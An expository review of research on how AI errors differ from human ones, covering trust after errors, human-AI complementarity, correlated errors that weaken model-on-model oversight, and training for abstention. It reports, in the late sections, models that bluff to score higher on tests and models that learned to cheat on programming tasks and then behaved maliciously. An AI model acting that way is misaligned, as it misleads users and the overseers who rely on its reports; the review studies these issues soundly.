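An experiment has to keep the number of errors the same to isolate the effect of where they fall. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, using sentences in which people described a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy. Some sentences were clearly about one product, such as "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too", while others, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one", could be about either.

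The researchers first had 54 people sort the sentences. They called a sentence easy if everyone got it right, difficult if 70% to 80% did, and impossible if only about half did. Three groups of 45 new participants then saw 30 sentences, ten of each kind, with labels from a fictitious classifier. Each group's classifier got eight labels wrong, all on one kind of sentence, so all three were 73% accurate. Participants said whether they agreed with each label, and at the end estimated how many labels were correct.

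| Where the eight errors fell | Labels participants agreed with | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

Participants underrated the classifier that failed on easy sentences and overrated the one that failed on impossible ones. The middle column suggests that they overlooked many errors on the impossible sentences, rather than forgiving them as understandable. Nobody had told participants the right answers, and on those sentences they agreed with 67% of the labels from a classifier that got only two of the ten right. Some explained that they agreed when in doubt.

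Participants also showed little sign of leniency towards the errors they did notice. Those whose classifier failed on impossible sentences disagreed with 14% of its labels but estimated that 22% were wrong.

The participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the experiment shows how people react to errors in general rather than to AI errors. When asked why the labels were wrong, they tended to blame the vague wording that had troubled them too, assuming that whatever had labelled the sentences found the same things hard.

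However, how easily people notice an error can't fully explain how much trust they lose. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with maths problems, participants knew that ChatGPT had failed, and they still lost more confidence in it when the problem was easy.

### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

People who lose confidence in a system don't always use it less. Anthis and colleagues measured use directly by having 577 American adults bid money to use an AI tool that draws diagrams.

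Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each diagram, they saw a sketch and a written prompt, and earned 10 cents if they correctly guessed whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. For half of the participants, the failures were all on the simplest diagrams, such as three boxes in a row. For the other half, the failures were on the most complex ones, which had up to seven boxes and sometimes a fork.

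Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. The bid decided only whether a participant bought, not how much they paid, so there was no advantage in bidding less than the chance was worth to them. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid

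bid = $0.50 × estimated probability of success

and a bid of 25 cents would therefore mean an estimated chance of 50%.

The mean bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This gap was no larger among people who had seen several errors than among those who had seen one.

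This is weak evidence that easy-task errors make no difference to use. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a gap of about 5 cents, and the result is consistent with a gap of about 3 cents, which would be as large as the effect of going from one error to three.

Errors of any kind also had little effect on bids. If participants had expected the success rate they saw to continue, the tool would have been worth 45 cents to them after one error and 25 cents after five, but their bids fell by only 6 cents. This is possibly because they now had to write the prompts themselves, so the tool's success with someone else's prompts was a rough guide to how they would do. Since four extra errors barely changed the bids, the bids are unlikely to reflect the subtler difference between an easy error and a hard one.

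The survey answers did show a difference. Participants rated, before and after the experiment, how useful they expected AI to be, and these ratings fell more when the errors were on easy diagrams. The gap was only 0.09 points, and it would have missed the usual threshold for significance if the test had allowed for a difference in either direction. But it fits the results of Dreyfuss and Raux, who also measured beliefs.

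### Why the easy errors did so little harm

The pattern of errors was easy to learn. Participants saw the diagrams in increasing or decreasing order of complexity, which grouped the failures together, and then saw a summary of the results. Someone who realised that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on complex ones. Their average bid might then hardly change, even though the errors had greatly affected their decisions.

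Anthis and colleagues suggest testing this with errors whose pattern is harder to spot, such as errors that depend on unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or with errors that follow no pattern. They expect both kinds to reduce use more than errors on easy tasks do. On their account, people need to understand a tool's limits clearly, whether or not those limits are like a person's.

The errors were also equally visible in both conditions, because every participant saw which diagrams had failed. In the study with jackets and laptops, by contrast, mistakes on hard sentences had the advantage of being difficult to notice.

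A third possibility is that people now expect AI's abilities to be uneven. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy-task errors bid significantly less than those who saw five hard-task errors. People who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. This finding is exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it is plausible. Anyone who has read about chatbots miscounting the letters in a word may not be shocked when one fails to draw three boxes. If so, strange errors reduce trust because people expect AI to be like a person, and the effect may shrink as fewer people expect that.

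### Errors that people miss

If people judge a system by the errors they notice, a well-written error may reduce their trust very little. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?*, using explanations of moral judgments. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, along with an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning sound and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inserting an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

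| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Mean trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

The 39.4% for missing steps overstates how often people spotted them, since 15.5% reported an error where there was none. Missing steps also damaged trust the least, and they were the most common flaw in reasoning that AI systems produced without any tampering. When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same error-finding task, the models were also much worse at spotting missing steps, so having one of them check the reasoning might not help much.

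Trust was tied mainly to agreement with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82), and people who agreed were also less likely to report an error. The correlation doesn't show which came first, and on moral questions, agreement is one of the few ways a reader can judge a conclusion. But it means users can trust a system because they like its answer, even if its reasoning is bad. Participants found fewer errors when the reasoning contained phrases such as "without doubt", but they did not trust the system any more or less.

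### Advisers that are always wrong

Users who miss one error may catch on after several, but Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that this depends on whether anyone reveals the right answers.

In their first two experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation, and in the second they didn't. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's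 answer to the fifth question:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

A bad record reduced the adviser's influence when there was feedback, but without feedback, even four wrong answers in a row made no difference. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the adviser's influence, because the student felt unsure about the fifth question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

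A third experiment, with 420 students, removed this problem. On the last question, the adviser now argued for the wrong answer after the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of students, compared with 38% for one that had always been right, a gap that could be due to chance. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21% and the always-right one 67%.

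The students had some ability to tell the adviser's true answers from its false ones. In the first two experiments combined, its answer to the first question, given before it had any track record, persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when the answer was true and 57% when it was false. Students in the second experiment also said afterwards that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one, but they didn't rely on the always-wrong adviser any less.

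The wrong answers were human ones in at least one sense. In a trial of the questions, 90 people got only 47% right, so the adviser was often defending an answer that people already find convincing. A system that makes this kind of mistake could keep its users' trust for a long time if they never learn the right answers. Jones and colleagues didn't include absurd answers, such as a recommendation to eat rocks, so we don't know how much sooner students would have caught on to an adviser that gave them. An ordinary chatbot also isn't instructed to defend falsehoods, so it may give way more easily when a user objects.

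### Is there a stricter standard for machines?

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. The AI was now GPT-5, and the human advisers were other participants, who also had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Everyone received feedback. The researchers didn't say whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly.

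On the last question, AI advisers that had always been right persuaded 90% of participants, while those that had been right half of the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A mixed record reduced the AI's influence far more than a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that seeing mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, but lowered confidence in the human in only one.

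Yet an AI that had been wrong half of the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had never been wrong. The AI had started out more persuasive. On the first question, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while the human advisers persuaded only 50%. In the 2015 experiment, students who had not yet seen the statistical model's forecasts also trusted it more than they trusted themselves. In both experiments, people trusted the machine more at first and lost that trust when they could see its errors.

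The comparison doesn't isolate people's attitudes to machines. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and the AI was probably better at physics, so people may have been responding to better arguments rather than granting a machine more authority.

How many errors people will tolerate also depends on how much trouble the errors cause. Papenmeier and colleagues describe an experiment by Kocielnik and others with a program that found meetings in emails and added them to a calendar. Users thought the program was less accurate when it was set to avoid false entries than when it was set to avoid missing meetings, presumably because an unwanted entry is easier to delete than a missed meeting is to recover. In the early experiments with the target-finding aid, by contrast, misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally.

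Two other findings in the same review suggest that developers can influence this tolerance without changing which errors a system makes. People reported more trust in a system when its makers claimed high accuracy, though the effect shrank once people had used the system and seen it do worse than claimed. Users who had some control over a system stayed about as satisfied with it even when its accuracy was fairly low.

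## When is it better for a machine to err differently from people?

People are less likely to catch a machine's mistakes if they tend to make the same ones. So when a person checks a machine's work, it can be safer for the machine to make errors that people rarely make.

Suppose a program reads 1,000 prescriptions and gets 50 of them (5%) wrong, and a pharmacist checks every one. If the pharmacist misses 10% of the program's errors, 5 misread prescriptions (0.5%) get through. But if the program makes the same kinds of mistakes as the pharmacist, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, the pharmacist might miss 60% of its errors. Then 30 misread prescriptions (3%) would get through, six times as many, even though the program's error rate hasn't changed. To let only 5 through, the program would have to cut its error rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

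Complementarity means that two decision makers do better together than either does alone. They must make errors on different cases, and someone must know whose answer to take when they disagree. The pharmacist in the example never overrules a correct reading. A pharmacist who wrongly changed 5% of the 950 correct readings would add about 48 errors to the 5 left uncaught, so the check would add more errors than it removed.

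If a person and a classifier each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly and have no errors in common, at least one of them is right about each photograph. A referee who always picked the right answer would therefore score 100. But they disagree on 20 photographs, and a referee who tossed a coin would get ten of those right on average and score 90, the same as either of them alone. Combining their answers improves on 90 only if the referee picks the right one more than half the time when they disagree.

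### Right answers that are hard to pick out

In practice, people and models often err on different questions, so choosing well between their answers could be much more accurate than relying on either one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that committees of people got 62.5% of a set of AI safety questions right and a model got 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 77%. When only one of them was right, it was more often the committee on questions about deceptive AI systems and the model on questions about bias and fairness. A user could rely on that pattern to decide which answer to follow, but only if it held for new questions.

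Without a rule for choosing between people and machines when they disagree, combining their answers can reduce accuracy. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), a pair of specially trained models and a panel of experts judged 89 management research pitches. The models were right about 56 of them (63%), the expert majority about 37 (42%), and at least one side about 69 (78%). Tossing a coin whenever the two sides disagreed would have given about 52%, well below the models' own 63%, and the researchers had no practical rule for doing better.

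### Confidence as a guide

One possible rule is to follow the person or the machine, whichever is more confident. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used confidence to combine the answers of people and image classifiers. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise, making 4,800 images. In the study, 145 people sorted the images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and five convolutional neural networks sorted the same images. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each, using the confidence of each.

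The confidence scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two networks. To see why this matters, take n equally good judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. A standard formula gives the number of fully independent judges they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.18 independent judges. The mixed pair, with a correlation of 0.4, is equivalent to 1.43, so its second judge adds more than twice as much (0.43 compared with 0.18).

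A person and a network together did better than two people or two networks only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. If one is much weaker, the independence of its answers doesn't make up for how little information they contain. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that the two could differ more in accuracy if the correlation were zero, but that there would still be a limit.

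Confidence mattered most on the noisiest images. Mixed pairs were 74.8% accurate when the statistical model used both partners' confidence and the categories each tended to get wrong, and 63.6% accurate when it used none of this information. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) also suggests that confidence is useful. Pairs gained 5.8% when the partners differed most in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy, and 2.1% when they differed least.

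Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate but also as independent as possible from human judgment. They note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate human thinking. Their conclusion applies only to systems that advise people, because a system that works alone gains nothing from independence if no person sees its answers.

### Doctors and language models

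Diagnosing a patient is harder than choosing between two answers because there are thousands of possible diagnoses. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared 40,762 responses from doctors with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Each response could list several diagnoses in order of likelihood. A program combined the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources.

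Four of the five models did better than the average doctor. But the models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and a single doctor supplied it in 30% to 38% of those cases. Adding one doctor therefore improved even the best model. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor.

Two models often made the same wrong diagnosis, but when a doctor and a model were both wrong, they tended to name different diseases. When doctors and models voted together, votes for wrong diagnoses were therefore scattered, while the correct diagnosis could get votes from both.

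The doctors never saw the models' answers, so the study can't show whether they would have used them well. The platform may also have favoured interesting cases over routine ones. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic.

### When a person has the last word

In most workplaces, a person sees the AI system's answer and then decides. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

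The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and others, which used AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
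|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at judging when to trust the AI. People who knew birds could tell when the AI had gone wrong, but those who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no sound basis for overruling it, and lowered its accuracy when they did.

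If this is right, human checks will become less useful on tasks where AI systems overtake people, unless the checkers get better at recognising the remaining errors. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should take part at all, legal and ethical reasons aside, when simply following the AI would give better results.

Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers designed the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the review and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, combinations did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations when participants didn't get this feedback, and better by 0.30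 when they did. The second figure is uncertain because its range includes zero, and no experiment varied only the feedback. But it fits Jones and colleagues' finding that their persuasive adviser's bad record reduced its influence only when students learned the right answers.

A more recent experiment shows that leaving the final decision to a person can improve results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, with help from a conventional planning program. Those who also saw a language model's suggestion outscored both people without the model and the model without a person, beating the better of the two by about 10%.

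### Errors that models share

A firm could avoid paying a human checker by having a second AI model check the first. As with the pharmacist, this works only if the second model doesn't make the same errors as the first.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

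*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that, among 130 models, those of similar ability from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Its measure extends error consistency (κ) to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it assigns to each option.

Two models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a weakness. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and good models may choose those more often. The best models could also agree on a correct answer that the test marks wrong. Even so, someone who treats agreement between two models as confirmation would be misled whenever both chose the same wrong option.

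The 2026 evidence on forecasting looks even stronger at first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

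But Spiro measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, so errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently choose probabilities that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86. The figures for people come from other research, so comparing people with models would need human forecasts on the same questions, scored the same way. Until then, Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence than Spiro's that models share mistakes.

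Spiro also found that the models were most overconfident on largely the same subjects on which people had been overconfident before ChatGPT's release. If models learn such biases from human writing, a human checker may share them. However, the comparison covers only five subjects, and the overlap could be due to chance.

### One model as the judge of another

Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge without an answer key compares each answer with the one it would have given. As Kim and colleagues explain, it therefore accepts every wrong answer it would have given and rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong. In their data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

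Goel and colleagues tested nine models as judges of other models' answers. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had done better, with 51% right compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy.

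Adding judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges by the formula above. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When several models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option.

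Choosing AI judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as different versions of Google's Gemini did. Six leading models were worth 1.88 independent judges. Adding five models with openly available weights raised this to 3.83, because their errors were less like those of the first six. This figure measures independence, not accuracy, so a panel that includes weaker models may still give worse verdicts.

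A different kind of judge doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built for grading. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these specialised judges. The cause could be similar training or unwritten conventions that the human graders followed.

Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes, because the weaker model could then supply correct answers to questions the stronger one had got wrong.

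### One fault in many places

Suppose 1,000 doctors each miss 1% of the patients with some disease, and each misses a different 1%. If all 1,000 switch to a single model that also misses 1%, the number of patients missed on a first visit stays the same. But a patient one doctor missed would have had a 99% chance of a correct diagnosis from the next, whereas a patient the model missed will get the same wrong answer from every clinic that uses it.

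Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting one crop everywhere. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than if those organisations had used less accurate but independent judgments.

Human errors only partly average out. If just one person judges each case, they don't average out at all, because pricing one customer's insurance policy too high doesn't correct another's that is priced too low. Even when several people judge the same case, they find some of the same things hard. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, a single doctor failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the combined list of five doctors lacked it in 22%. If the doctors' misses had been independent, all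 five would have missed it in only about 3% of cases. Some of the gap between 22% and 3% arises because the combined list was limited to five diagnoses, so it could leave out a correct one that a single doctor had suggested.

Language models seem to vary less than people even when they have no incentive to agree. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes games in which players choose among several options. When there was no reward for matching, the models' choices were much more alike than people's. When the game rewarded players for choosing differently from one another, people did far better than the models.

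Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. If all 20 firms used the same model, they would interview the same people and turn away the other 75%.

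Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the firms' agreement was not unjust. In a simulation where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work were more likely to get a job they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and the ones they turned down went to others. Firms did best when they used the newest models, which shared more errors than randomly selected models but were more accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes exclusion more likely, but argues that several equally good algorithms provide more information than one.

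The developer of a shared model can also correct a fault everywhere with one update, whereas nobody can correct every surgeon at once. But a bad update can spread just as quickly, and if every clinic uses the same model, no clinic's results will look unusual enough to reveal the fault.

### When a second judgment can't help

Errors that differ from human ones help only if someone checks the machine's decision before it causes harm. If the pharmacist had time to check only one prescription in ten, chosen at random, 45 of the program's 50 errors would go out unchecked. Overall, 4.55% of prescriptions would be wrong if the pharmacist missed 10% of the errors among those checked, and 4.8% if the pharmacist missed 60%. With so few checks, it hardly matters whether the program and the pharmacist make the same mistakes, and the only effective remedy is a program that makes fewer or less harmful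 errors. The same is true of systems that act faster than anyone can intervene.

The checker must also be able to recognise the error. Steyvers and colleagues give examples of distorted images that most of the networks but almost none of the people identified correctly. The people had low confidence in their answers, so they had reason to defer to the machine. By contrast, Jones and colleagues' adviser led many students to abandon correct answers they had been confident about.

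An error with a strange cause doesn't always look strange. If the receipt software enters a total of 17 as 4,700, the bookkeeper will notice the error at once. If it misreads green ink and enters 19, the bookkeeper has no reason to doubt the number, despite being able to read the receipt correctly. To catch that error, the bookkeeper would have to check the receipt, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

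## Can a system be trained to make more human-like mistakes?

Training can make a system's mistakes more human-like to some extent. Developers can train an image classifier to use the cues that people use, and a language model to admit ignorance or behave like a considerate person. But each kind of training changes only some features of a system's errors, and training that relies on people's approval can make errors harder to notice.

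### Shape instead of texture

Standard image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, suspected that this bias came from the training photographs, which can often be labeled by texture alone. They repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A repainted cat keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur, so a network trained on these images has to learn the outline.

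When shape and texture conflicted, a network trained only on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network and 96% for people. It was also more accurate than the standard network on most kinds of distorted pictures, though not on blurred ones. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60%, compared with 76% for the standard network. A network trained on both kinds of picture, then trained further on the ordinary ones, reached almost 77%.

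The network trained only on repainted pictures had an error consistency (κ) with people of 0.195, compared with 0.068 for a standard network. Geirhos and colleagues also tested two networks that had presumably learned from both kinds of picture, and these scored 0.066 and 0.098. Training only on repainted pictures therefore made errors noticeably more human-like but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the training that preserved accuracy changed the errors little. Part of the rise to 0.195 may come from the limit on κ, since a network that relies on shape gets more of these images right.

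Milder changes to the training pictures, such as blur, noise and altered colours, are less promising. They made a ResNet's errors less like people's. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, they also made a vision transformer rely more on shape, but did not significantly change its error consistency with people.

Whether these networks depend on texture is disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They found that the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small parts of an object's form. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. If texture is informative in a satellite image, training a model to ignore it could make the model less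 accurate.

Human-like errors have also appeared without any training aimed at them. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested Imagen, Google's image generator, as a classifier and found that its errors were more like people's than those of any earlier model, though people's errors still resembled each other's much more closely. On a newer set of altered images, *LAION-C* (2025) reports error agreement (κ) of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

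### Learning what people find similar

Another approach is to teach a model which things people consider alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, the source of the example of the fox, the starfish and the cat. They started with an existing collection of human answers to such puzzles, covering 1,854 objects. The collection was too small to retrain a large model directly, so they used it to adjust a "teacher" model until its similarity judgments matched people's. They then used the teacher to judge many more trios of ImageNet photographs, and trained other vision models to reproduce its judgments.

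The teacher gives a probability for each of the three possible pairs in a trio. For example, it might give 80% to fox and cat as the most similar pair, and 10% to each of the others. The model in training gives probabilities of its own, and its loss on that trio is

loss = Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the model's, and the sum covers all three pairs. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Because the model has to match the teacher's doubts as well as its choices, it learns which trios people find ambiguous. A further penalty keeps it from straying too far from what it already knew.

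The researchers tested the models on new judgments from 473 people. On trios from broadly different categories, training raised the models' agreement with the majority human answer from between 36% and 57% to between 66% and 69%. Guessing would give 33%, and an individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On these trios, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

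Training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when the researchers gave four models one labelled example of each category in ten sets of images. It raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong and people don't, so the models made fewer of the errors that people find strange. These gains don't show whether the remaining errors are on pictures that people also get wrong.

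The training may also make wrong answers easier to understand. Before the training, one model treated lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it grouped them with other animals. If it mislabels a lizard, it might therefore be more likely to choose another animal. But Muttenthaler and colleagues don't recommend copying people completely, because human judgment has its own flaws and contradictions.

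### Rewarding "I don't know"

A language model that answered "I don't know" when it was likely to be wrong would give users a familiar warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often guess instead. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

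The problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a large collection. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will give false answers about at least a fifth of birthdays right after pretraining. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage this.

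Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right has a higher expected score if it guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose that a test state a confidence threshold, t, in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

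expected score = p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering when its confidence is above the threshold and declining otherwise.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The careful model declines the other 40, while the bluffing model guesses and gets ten of them right and 30 wrong. Their scores are:

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Careful model | Bluffing model |
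|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(For a threshold of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Under ordinary grading, a developer who picks the higher-scoring model gets the one that gave 30 false answers.

Bluffing is also a human habit. Students guess on multiple-choice exams and pad out written answers, and some exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have deducted points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Outside school, people learn that it is embarrassing to make up an answer, such as someone's birthday. A model that bluffs already behaves like a person in an exam, so a developer who wants human-like errors has to decide which human behaviour to copy.

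Results from 2026 suggest that rewarding abstention works if the reward is set carefully. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models.

*KARL* (2026) describes a problem with a fixed scheme that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If three responses are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know", the fourth is reinforced. The method also divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores, so declining would be reinforced just as strongly in this group if it earned −0.9 instead of 0. Early in training, when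 many groups contain no right answer, the model can learn to decline almost everything and never recover.

How readily a model should decline to answer also depends on how the answer will be used. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user sets a risk level t between 0 and 1, and declining earns 2t − 1 points. If right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining only when p is greater than t, the same rule as in the proposed tests. A user could set a low t for restaurant tips and a high one for drug doses.

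All these schemes depend on the model having some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. They can get it to leave a question blank instead of making a doubtful guess, but a model that is 95% confident in a false answer will still give it if the threshold for answering is 90%.

### Human-like character

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company hopes they will have. The company wants these to be human-like, because people have experience with human-like minds and very little with other kinds. This resembles the argument for human-like errors, but it concerns values rather than accuracy.

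Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) suggests why training might produce such a character. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many characters, real and fictional, in its training text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior more widely. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave maliciously elsewhere, as if the training had selected the kind of character who cheats. They did so less when they had been told to cheat, since someone who cheats on request need not be dishonest.

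The account therefore predicts that some failures will make sense psychologically. A developer could anticipate them by asking what sort of person would do what the training rewards. The account is much less useful for predicting failures unrelated to character. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots answered as high as 6 and 7. One likely cause is that models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

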